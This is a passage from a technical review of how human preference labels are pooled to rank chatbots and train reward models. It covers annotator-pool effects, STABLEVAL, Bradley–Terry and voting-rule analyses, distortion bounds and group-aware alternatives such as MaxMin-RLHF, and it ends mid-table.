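With only two people per pool, the votes are hard to merge, because the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The pools still gave different answers on 23.6% of these, including 9.2% where they picked opposite winners. On 246 similar items from MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different answers on 30.5%, including 8.5% where they picked opposite winners. In each dataset, both pools still produced the same ranking of the six models.

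Jha also ranked the models on all 10,461 MultiPref comparisons, using several rules for split pools. Under the rule "A > B > Tie", A wins if either person chose A, and otherwise B wins if either chose B. Kendall's τ measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed.

| Rule for split pools | Pools' answers differ | Opposite winners | Kendall's τ | Models that change place |
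|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > Tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 1.00 | 0 of 6 |
| Use only unanimous pools | 23.6% | 9.2% | 1.00 | 0 of 6 |
| Call every split a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 1.00 | 0 of 6 |
| B > Tie > A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 1.00 | 0 of 6 |
| A > Tie > B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 0.47 | 4 of 6 |

The number of reversals poorly predicts whether the ranking will change. The first rule reverses the winner in 29.8% of comparisons but leaves the ranking intact, while the last reverses fewer and moves four models. A τ of 0.47 means that 4 of the 15 pairs of models are in a different order.

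Jha calls the last result an artefact of the data, in which B wins 1.78 times as often as A. That may be right, since the mirror-image rule, which favours B, changes nothing. But if every model had appeared equally often as A and as B, favouring A should have helped them all about equally, so it would be useful to know whether the models were balanced this way. An evaluator can avoid the issue by calling every split a tie, which treats both positions alike.

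The 9.2% also doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. Suppose everyone comes from the same population, in which 80% prefer reply A and 20% prefer reply B. Two randomly chosen pairs of people who are each unanimous will pick opposite winners

$$\frac{2(0.8^2)(0.2^2)}{(0.8^2+0.2^2)^2}\approx 11\%$$

of the time. To isolate the effect of expertise, Jha would need to shuffle people between the pools and check whether the reversals became less common.

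Even so, the result matters to anyone who relies on individual labels, because a different set of annotators would have changed some of them. This is true whether the reversals come from expertise or from chance in who was hired.

Older evidence from *Chatbot Arena* (2024) suggests at least some real difference in quality between users' and experts' judgements. Arena users agreed with experts 72–83% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 79.4% of the time in one test set and 89.8% in the other. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the gap to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

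### Would a longer leaderboard change?

An unchanged ranking of six models may not be very reassuring, because with so few models the gaps between places are large. Jha found that switching pools shifted the models' win rates with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, and that the difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two neighbours on the leaderboard were only 0.8 points apart, so they had about a 38% chance of swapping places.

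To estimate what would happen on longer leaderboards, Jha kept the distance between the best and worst models fixed and spread more models evenly between them.

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model changes place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

These figures closely match the formula

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{s}\right)^{K-1},$$

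where $K$ is the number of models, $g$ is the gap, $s$ is 2.6 points and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The estimate thus assumes that pool effects are roughly normal, independent across models and as large on other leaderboards as on this one. Jha had only six models with which to check those assumptions.

As the main check, Jha resampled the comparisons and recalculated both rankings. At least one model changed place in 28.2% of the resamples, almost the same as the 28.1% estimated for six evenly spaced models. But the real models were not evenly spaced. If one pair alone has a 38% chance of swapping, the chance of a change anywhere on the leaderboard can't be only 28%. Putting the real gaps into the formula gives about 60%. The resampling kept the same annotators' answers and changed only the mix of comparisons, so it measures something different from the formula, and the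 close match seems to be a coincidence.

Uneven gaps make a change more likely when the distance from top to bottom is fixed, so 0.86 is probably too low for a ten-model board with the same spread and pool effects. However, a single swap between neighbours counts as a change. Under Jha's assumptions, we'd expect about 2 of the 45 pairs on a ten-model board to change order, for a τ of about 0.9. Readers could still rely on the ranking to see which models are near the top, but not to tell whether a model is third or fourth.

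In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models in conversations on topics the participants chose. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

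Some of this movement is probably noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But noise should also have affected the ethnic and political groups, so the larger shift for age looks real. First place was much more certain. After Petrova and colleagues weighted the results to match the population, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall.

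The tie rate also varied with the question and the group of people asked. People called a tie on 10% of comparisons when asked for an overall winner, but on 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. For the overall winner, the tie rate rose from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest. If a tie counts as half a win, a group that calls more ties will produce win rates closer to 50%, even if its members prefer the same models as other groups.

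### AI judges and the crowd

Jha also compared three open-weight AI judges with the two MultiPref pools. The table includes only the comparisons where a judge gave the same answer whichever of the two replies came first.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
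| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd. When Jha included every comparison, as the original plan specified, the differences fell to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three were no longer clearly different from zero. It is therefore plausible that the judges favour the crowd's view, but only by a small margin.

It is unclear why the judges lean towards the crowd. Jha first suspected that noise in their answers was hiding part of the effect. If so, more consistent judges would lean further towards the crowd, but they leaned less, and Jha withdrew the explanation. The lean may instead come from training on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha couldn't check this without knowing the judges' training data.

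Other choices affected the judges far more than the pool did. Switching the order of the replies changed which one the judges preferred in 24% to 45% of comparisons. When Jha changed only the output format, from a structured answer to a single digit, one judge's answers matched its earlier ones only 47.2% of the time. Evaluators should fix these problems before addressing a lean of a few points, but they should still report which pool supplied the human labels.

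### How STABLEVAL combines votes

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that makes rankings less sensitive to individual annotators. The rule builds on the Dawid–Skene method and assumes that every reply has a true quality level, such as incorrect, partly correct or correct.

The first part is essentially Dawid–Skene, with some smoothing to avoid extreme estimates from small samples. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, the same kind of table of error rates. A strict annotator's matrix, for example, will show a high chance of labelling correct replies "partly correct". The method uses the labels and these error rates to calculate $\gamma_{ic}$, the probability that reply $i$ has quality level $c$.

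The difference is in the last step. The version of Dawid–Skene that Bonagiri and colleagues use for comparison keeps only the most probable level. STABLEVAL instead gives each reply its expected credit,

$$\text{credit}(i)=\sum_c \gamma_{ic}v(c),$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of level $c$. Suppose the three levels are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and their probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The expected credit is 0.75, whereas the most probable level would give the reply full credit. A model's score is the average credit of its replies.

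Bonagiri and colleagues define ranking stability as the average similarity between the ranking from all annotators, $R$, and the rankings from random subsets of them, $R'$:

$$\text{Stability}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{R'}\left[\tau_b\big(\text{rank}(S_R),\text{rank}(S_{R'})\big)\right].$$

Here $S$ is the scoring method and $\tau_b$ is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties. This definition of stability doesn't measure accuracy. An alphabetical ranking of models would be perfectly stable, so stability is useful only alongside evidence that the ranking is accurate.

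For real datasets, Bonagiri and colleagues report how much a model's rank varied across subsets of annotators. Lower numbers are better.

| Dataset | Systems | Annotators | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6 | 65 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

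STABLEVAL was the steadiest method on MT-Bench, but with all annotators included it ranked the six models in the same order as majority vote did. On MSLR it was less steady than the simpler methods, probably because two annotators and 39 summaries are too little data to estimate reliability.

In simulations with three to nine labels per item, STABLEVAL and Dawid–Skene had identical stability scores, between 0.989 and 0.992. Majority vote scored slightly lower, at 0.985 to 0.988. Dawid–Skene estimated the models' true scores more accurately than STABLEVAL in every simulation, and with only three labels per item, even majority vote was more accurate than STABLEVAL. STABLEVAL's advantage over majority vote was clearer when many annotators were adversarial. With 40% adversarial annotators, STABLEVAL ordered 99.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.8% for majority vote and 99.7% for Dawid–Skene.

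The paper also argues that majority vote must be unstable whenever a single vote decides at least one item, but this holds only if the models' scores are close enough for that item to matter. In QAGS, about a third of the summary sentences had a 2–1 split among their three yes-or-no labels, yet the ranking by majority vote never changed.

### Does a reply have one true quality?

STABLEVAL's assumption of a true quality level is reasonable for a maths answer but fits preferences less well. MT-Bench voters compared two replies, so Bonagiri and colleagues had to convert each vote into two quality labels. They labelled the winner "correct" and the loser "incorrect", or both replies "partly correct" if there was a tie.

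This conversion can create disagreement where there is none. If everyone prefers Vicuna's reply to LLaMA's and GPT-4's reply to Vicuna's, Vicuna's reply is labelled "correct" in the first comparison and "incorrect" in the second. STABLEVAL would attribute the conflict to annotator error, because its model doesn't include the opponent. Some of the low agreement that made MT-Bench look like a good test of the method must therefore come from the conversion. Bonagiri and colleagues tried six ways to convert the votes, and the only change in the ranking was a swap between the top two models, but all six ignored the opponent.

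People can also disagree about the same pair of replies without making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of MultiPref comparisons, excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers assigned one or more likely causes to each disagreement in a sample of these comparisons. Reply length was a likely cause in 38%, formatting in 20%, an unclear prompt in 20% and errors in the replies in only 14%.

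These causes are the researchers' interpretations, and the researchers agreed moderately on them (Cohen's kappa of 0.59). A difference in length also doesn't prove that length decided the vote. Still, it is hard to say what an answer's true quality would be when one person wants a short answer and another wants a detailed one.

Expected credit doesn't solve this problem, although it looks a little like a soft label. Suppose 60% of people prefer one reply and the method estimates that each annotator is right 60% of the time. If both replies were equally likely to be better at the outset, a 6–4 vote gives the preferred reply a probability of

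$$\frac{0.6^6\,0.4^4}{0.6^6\,0.4^4+0.4^6\,0.6^4}\approx 0.69.$$

A 60–40 vote raises the estimated probability that the majority's preferred reply is better to 0.9997, even though people are just as divided as before. A soft label would stay at 0.6. Expected credit therefore preserves uncertainty about which reply is better, but that uncertainty disappears with enough annotators, even if they still disagree.

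The assumption that each model can be given a single score also fails when models resemble each other, according to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a study of Arena votes. One possible explanation is that voters have different tastes, but the Arena data can't separate this from the effect of seeing two similar replies side by side.

### When reversals cancel out

Suppose a different pool reverses the winner in a share $r$ of a model's $n$ comparisons. If each reversal is independent and equally likely to help or hurt the model, its win rate will typically move by about

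$$\sqrt{\frac{r}{n}}.$$

The standard error of a 9.2% reversal rate is about 3 percentage points with 100 comparisons, 1 point with 1,000 and 0.3 points with 10,000. More comparisons make the ranking more reliable, as long as the models aren't too close together.

Reversals don't cancel out if they favour one side. If 60% of the reversals help a model and 40% hurt it, its win rate rises by $0.092\times(0.6-0.4)$, or 1.8 percentage points, however many comparisons the evaluator collects. This could easily happen if one pool prefers longer replies and some models write more than others. Adding people from the same pool wouldn't remove this shift, because it would only measure that pool's preference more precisely.

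The MultiPref results seem to include both reversals that cancel out and reversals that consistently favour some models. Under the "A > B > Tie" rule, the pools picked opposite winners on 29.8% of comparisons, and each model appeared in about 3,500 comparisons on average. Reversals in random directions, together with changes between a tie and a win, would typically move a win rate by about 1 point. The actual shifts had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A model that lost out on every reversal would have fallen by about 30 points, so most of the reversals must have cancelled out, but the remaining shift is larger than we'd expect from chance alone. Votes by the same annotator aren't fully independent, which could account for some of the excess.

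Averaging also can't help a system that uses the labels one at a time. If an AI judge chooses which reply to show each user, a lucky choice for one user doesn't correct a wrong choice for another. Jha suggests that the same problem affects reward models, which learn from individual preferences how to score replies, but tested only the judges.

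## Reward models trained on pooled preferences

Developers use people's preferences to train chatbots as well as to rank them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model that scores replies. The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. They can also use the reward model to evaluate replies, for example to pick the best of several.

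Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two replies have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The reply with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the difference is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for who is choosing. When annotators disagree, fitting still produces one reward per reply, so pooling their choices is an aggregation rule, even if the developers don't think of it as one.

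### The majority's favourite can come second

Suppose 60 people rank three replies A > B > C and 40 people rank them B > C > A.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A wins every head-to-head vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But B has a higher average win rate, or Borda count, because everyone prefers it to C. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks replies by Borda count if every pair is equally common in the data and the model can give each reply any reward. The fit therefore ranks B first.

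This happens because, at the best fit, each reply's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. For A, this means that

$$\sigma(r_A-r_B)+\sigma(r_A-r_C)=0.6+0.6.$$

Solving this equation together with those for B and C gives rewards of 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The fitted model predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, 78% prefer A to C and 82% prefer B to C. The actual figures are 60%, 60% and 100%. The model matches each reply's average over its two comparisons, but all three of its predictions are wrong, and more votes in the same proportions wouldn't correct them.

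Suppose one chatbot always gives reply A and another always gives reply B. An evaluator who scores them with the reward model will conclude that the second fits people's preferences better, even though the first wins 60 to 40 when the same 100 people compare the two directly.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which produces hard labels, reverses the result. A then wins two contests, B one and C none, so A gets the highest reward. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that many prominent systems take this step, which turns the fit into another voting rule, Copeland's, which counts majority victories. Fitting soft labels, which record the share of votes for each reply, gives the same rewards as fitting every vote, so B still gets the highest reward in this example.

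Neither result is a mistake, since A is the first choice of 60 people but the last choice of the other 40, while B is nobody's last choice. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count favours broad acceptability, and cite the old criticism that this gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones.

The order also depends on which replies people compare. Suppose developers draw both replies in each comparison from the same pool, in which C's share is $c$. If we count a reply's comparison with itself as a tie, B's Borda count exceeds A's by $0.5c-0.1$, so B comes first only if C makes up more than 20% of the pool. If the pool contains four near-copies of A and one each of B and C, C's share is a sixth and A comes first, although nobody's opinion has changed. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so a pool could easily be skewed in this way. Halpern and colleagues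 describe a corrected fit that gives less weight to replies with many near-copies, but developers then have to decide how similar two replies must be to count as copies.

Annotators could exploit the rule too. If more than 20 of the 60 people who prefer A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall below 0.6 and A would come first. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give people no reason to lie. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which the system follows the ranking of one randomly chosen person.

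### A vote doesn't record how much people care

The second example has only two replies. For 60 people, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.5. For the other 40, A is worth nothing and B is worth 1. If everyone picks the reply they prefer, A wins 60 to 40. But B has the much higher mean utility:

$$0.6\times0.5+0.4\times1=0.70,\quad\text{against}\quad 0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0=0.36.$$

With two replies, majority vote and the Borda count agree, so switching between them can't help. The comparisons don't contain the information that would favour B.

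But people may not always pick the reply they prefer, and their inconsistency can carry some of the missing information. Suppose each person picks $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(a)-u(b)))$, where $u$ is that person's own utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably people follow their preferences. At $\beta=5$, the 60 people who slightly prefer A pick it only 62% of the time, while the other 40 almost always pick B, so B wins with 62% of the vote. A wins only if $\beta$ is above about 16, which means the 60 people must pick A at least five times in six.

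Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who is choosing or what instructions they had. In their hypothetical example, a college admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users but much worse for those who needed the information.

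They also prove that if hidden context affects every reply in the same random way, as slips of attention might, the Bradley–Terry fit generally ranks replies by mean utility. When it affects some replies differently from others, no method that uses only such comparisons can recover the order of mean utilities in every case, even with unlimited data. Mean utility isn't always the better target, though, because it gives people with extreme preferences a lot of influence, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

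Their experiment used a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to draw out harmful replies (jailbreaks). An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgement preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness. They then trained a model to predict a distribution of rewards for each reply, and scored replies by the bottom 1% of that distribution. This model preferred the harmful reply 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. When replies weren't scored by the bottom 1%, the same model preferred the harmful reply 32% of the time, so predicting a distribution didn't reduce jailbreaks by itself. Scoring by the bottom of the distribution is an aggregation rule,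 similar to a low threshold for flagging unsafe replies.

### How reward models and AI judges treat split votes

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models and AI judges detect when people disagree. They used MultiPref and another preference dataset, HelpSteer2, in which annotators' preferences diverged on 24% of comparisons. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out examples with high disagreement, so they used the full set of annotations.

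One reward model learned to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. Where annotators agreed on a winner, the model's scores for the two replies differed by 1.57 points on average. The difference was 0.86 where most annotators called a tie and 1.34 where annotators strongly preferred opposite replies. The model therefore scored strongly divided pairs more like clear wins than like ties.

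Training a Bradley–Terry reward model on every vote, rather than on majority labels, didn't make it better at identifying pairs that divided people. On MultiPref, it lowered the model's average confidence from 79% to 67% where people agreed on a winner, and from 66% to 58% where they agreed on a tie. The difference between the two rewards identified divided pairs with a ROC AUC of 0.438, compared with 0.458 for majority labels. Both are slightly worse than guessing, which would score 0.5. A Bradley–Terry model can only represent disagreement by moving the two rewards closer together, which is also how it represents a tie.

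Even if the reward model captures a division correctly, training the chatbot can remove it. Without other constraints, the best policy (the chatbot's probabilities of giving each reply) is

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{s\,r(a)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original chatbot and $s$ is the strength of the training. A 60–40 split between two replies corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41. If the original chatbot gave both equally often, the trained one gives the more popular reply 60% of the time at $s=1$ but 98% at $s=10$. Scoring the reward model against soft labels would not reveal this change.

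AI judges also treated pairs of replies that people disagreed about much like pairs with an agreed winner. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 73.1% of cases where people agreed on one, 73.8% where their preferences diverged and 42.6% where they agreed on a tie. When people disagreed about whether a reply that complied with a request was better than one that refused, the judge systematically favoured compliance, choosing it 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

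This can change the conclusions drawn from a whole benchmark. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their method identified as the most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. On six others, a model asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and the judge preferred another reply in five of those cases. A model deliberately trained to refuse or ask for clarification in such cases would therefore score lower.

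Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks of general ability. That seems reasonable for measuring ability, but it is another form of consensus filtering. If the removed prompts are mostly about when to refuse, the score on the remaining prompts is little evidence of whether people like the model's refusals.

### How much can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with "distortion", the highest achievable mean utility divided by the mean utility of the policy a method chooses. They assume utilities between 0 and 1 and report each method's worst case over all possible populations. In the two-reply example, choosing A gives a distortion of $0.70/0.36\approx1.9$.

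Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose reply A is worth 1 to 20% of people, who get nothing from any other reply. To the other 80%, A is worth nothing and every other reply is worth 0.1. At $\beta=5$, A wins

$$0.2\times\sigma(5)+0.8\times\sigma(-0.5)\approx0.50$$

of its comparisons, and the other replies also beat each other half the time. The votes look like coin tosses, so no method can identify A, although its mean utility is 0.20 and that of every other reply is 0.08. Gölz and colleagues use this kind of population to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

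$$D=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible replies. They also prove that the Borda count, and therefore RLHF without a penalty for straying from the original chatbot, never does worse than $D^2$.

| $\beta$ | Chance of picking a reply worth 0.5 more | Best possible guarantee, $D$ | Upper limit for Borda, $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
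| 5 | 92% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large $\beta$, Borda's worst case is at least about $\beta$, twice the best possible guarantee. The same limits apply to Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, which uses a Bradley–Terry fit. Its top model could give users much less utility on average than a lower-ranked one, though the theorem doesn't show this has happened.

With the penalty, RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially in $\beta$. The three-reply example shows part of the reason. The fit gives B a higher reward than A because everyone prefers B to C. If the original chatbot almost never produces C and the penalty keeps C rare, training mostly chooses between A and B, and it will favour B although 60% of people prefer A. In the proof, most comparisons involve a reply that the chatbot hardly ever gives, so the fit loses accuracy on the replies the chatbot usually gives.

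*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original paper, traces the exponential growth to this mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies the original chatbot gives. The analysis covers a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. If no reply is more than $e^B$ times as common in one set as in the other, the distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to $\beta B$. Without a mismatch, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons between replies that the chatbot produces, which is much easier than replacing RLHF. Some loss is still unavoidable, and no particular group is guaranteed a good result.

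### Predicting a distribution of rewards

One alternative to a single pooled reward is a distributional reward model, such as the one Siththaranjan and colleagues trained, which predicts a range of rewards for each reply. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that predicts a mean and a variance and distinguishes slight preferences from strong ones. On MultiPref, it predicted people's choices with 66.4% accuracy, almost the same as the ordinary model's 66.3%, but its ROC AUC for finding pairs of replies that people disagreed about was 0.615, compared with the ordinary model's 0.458. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would see no reason to use it. An AUC of 0.615 is still low, so the model would miss many of these pairs or wrongly flag many others.

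Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identified a problem with such models. The predicted probability that people prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\mu$ is a reply's mean reward and $s$ is its standard deviation. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine how large the disagreement is.

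Fang and colleagues solve this by collecting two more yes-or-no labels on each reply, for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1 and the reply exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, its quality must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. They report that their method did better than others on four datasets with split votes, both for the reward models and for chatbots trained with them. But the extra labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so the tests don't show whether the predicted spread matches the spread of people's opinions of a reply.

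### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, estimate a separate reward for each group of people and train the chatbot to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst:

$$\max_\pi\min_g\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r_g(a)],$$

with the usual penalty for straying from the original chatbot. The method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. It alternates between assigning people to groups and fitting each group's reward.

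Chakraborty and colleagues first tested ordinary RLHF on film reviews with GPT-2, an early language model. The majority wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. In further tests with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, a larger model, they found that the max-min objective served diverse groups better.

In the two-reply example, always giving B yields a utility of 0.5 for the 60 people and 1 for the other 40. The max-min policy gives A 45% of the time and B 55%, so everyone gets 0.545. This raises the worse-off group's utility by 0.045 but lowers the mean from 0.70 to 0.545. The policy would be the same if the second group contained only one person.

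Identifying the worst-off group requires rewards that are comparable across groups. A Bradley–Terry fit determines only the differences between rewards, so adding 1 to every reward in one group changes none of the predictions but may change which group counts as worst off. Developers have to choose each group's zero point in some other way, and that choice can determine the result.

### Voting rules and group-specific policies

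Nash learning from human feedback does not use a reward model. It looks for a policy whose replies win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other policy. Without a penalty, this is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If one reply wins every head-to-head vote, the policy always gives that reply. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, it gives each reply a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, $D$, with or without the penalty.

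The next table shows what each rule selects in the two examples if there is no penalty and everyone picks the reply they prefer.

| Rule | 60 rank A > B > C, 40 rank B > C > A | 60 slightly prefer A, 40 strongly prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | B | A |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | A | A |
| Nash learning | A | A |
| Highest mean utility | Unknown without utilities | B |
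| Max-min | Unknown without utilities | A 45%, B 55% |

Nash learning has a good worst-case guarantee, but it still picks the reply with the lower mean utility in the second example. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes another rule, meant to produce policies that reflect groups in proportion to their size.

Other researchers keep the reward model but try to make it respect basic voting principles. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), as summarised in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), proves that a reward model that adds up weighted features of a reply can rank two replies in the opposite order from every voter. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all comparisons, so the model may get a unanimous comparison wrong in order to fit others better. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that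 broke the unanimity principle, and a similar one for majorities, less often than the Bradley–Terry version on synthetic and real preferences. The algorithm applies only to reward models that add up weighted features, and the computation it needs is a problem when there are many replies.

Developers can also give different groups different replies instead of looking for one policy that suits everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for doing this, even when the groups overlap. The researchers tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and on simulated ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", for which Claude Haiku 4.5 played people of different ages, education levels and tastes. The method learned from one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers used ratings from other people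 in the same datasets to calculate distortion for the worst-served group.

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Group-specific policies | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method, one policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, each option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the coffees, both methods that used one policy for everyone raised average utility above that of a random coffee but made several groups worse off. An evaluator who reports the average would conclude that training made the policy fit people's preferences better, while one who reports the worst-served group would conclude the opposite.

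Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of ratings, so the gaps may be larger than for arbitrary groups. They didn't test an ordinary reward model or train a chatbot. They also limited how far any policy could move from equal probabilities, which helps keep the distortion low.

### When pooling is good enough

Pooling has strong practical advantages. It works with anonymous annotators who each make a single comparison, and it uses all the data to fit one model. Training a separate model for every combination of ten overlapping yes-or-no traits would require data on up to 1,024 groups. Pooling also works well in theory if the disagreement is mostly random error, or if people broadly want the same replies. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* goes further, concluding in its lay summary that RLHF doesn't usually break down merely because users differ.

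The evidence against pooling is also somewhat indirect. The distortion bounds describe worst cases, and many tests of the alternatives use groups that the researchers created. For example, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) divides 60 simulated raters into three groups, which prefer concise, detailed or technical replies. Such tests show that a method can find differences the researchers built in, but real differences may be smaller or harder to detect.

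*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) found that separate reward models for groups of workers matched each group's preferences better than a shared model did. It leaves open whether the gain is worth the extra computing. It also tested only the reward models, using known preferences, and not chatbots trained with them.

More convincing evidence would come from asking the same people to rank several replies to each prompt and to rate how much each reply is worth to them. Researchers could then measure how often the Borda count, head-to-head votes and mean ratings select different replies. If the selected replies rarely differ on ordinary prompts, pooling is probably adequate for choosing replies to those prompts. One person's 4 may be another's 3, so researchers would also need to check that the result doesn't depend on how they rescale the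 ratings.

Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to estimate how common each type of preference is.

The final test would be to train one chatbot on pooled preferences and others on group preferences, then have new people from each group compare them. Pooled accuracy on held-out votes isn't enough, because a pooled model can predict the average vote well while serving a small group badly. By the formula Lee used for chatbot comparisons, researchers would need about 1,050 judgements from a group for a 90% chance of detecting that it prefers its own chatbot by 55% to 45%. With 100 judgements per group, they would probably find no significant difference even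 if every group had a preference of that size.

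## Which aggregation rule fits which claim about oversight

Evaluators use human judgements to support claims about overseeing AI, for example that a classifier follows a platform's policy or that an AI judge can replace human raters. An aggregation rule that suits one claim can be misleading for another. The seven cases give some idea of how much the choice of rule matters, but in several of them the researchers changed other things at the same time.

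| What people judged | Rules compared | What changed | What didn't | Did only the rule vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | Majority vote; individual answers with slips removed | One model's ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726 | On word meanings, a perfect majority predictor still scored 99.7% | Yes |
| Safety of chatbot replies | Majority vote; 10% threshold | The share of unsafe conversations rose from 24% to 92% | In another benchmark, union and unanimity ranked models similarly (correlation of 0.91) | Nearly (104 raters against about 120) |
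| Inference between sentences | All items against a majority; unanimous items only | Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to match people overall but fell short on unanimous items | Breaking 28 ties the other way moved accuracy by at most 0.7 points | For the ties, yes; the other comparison also changed the items |
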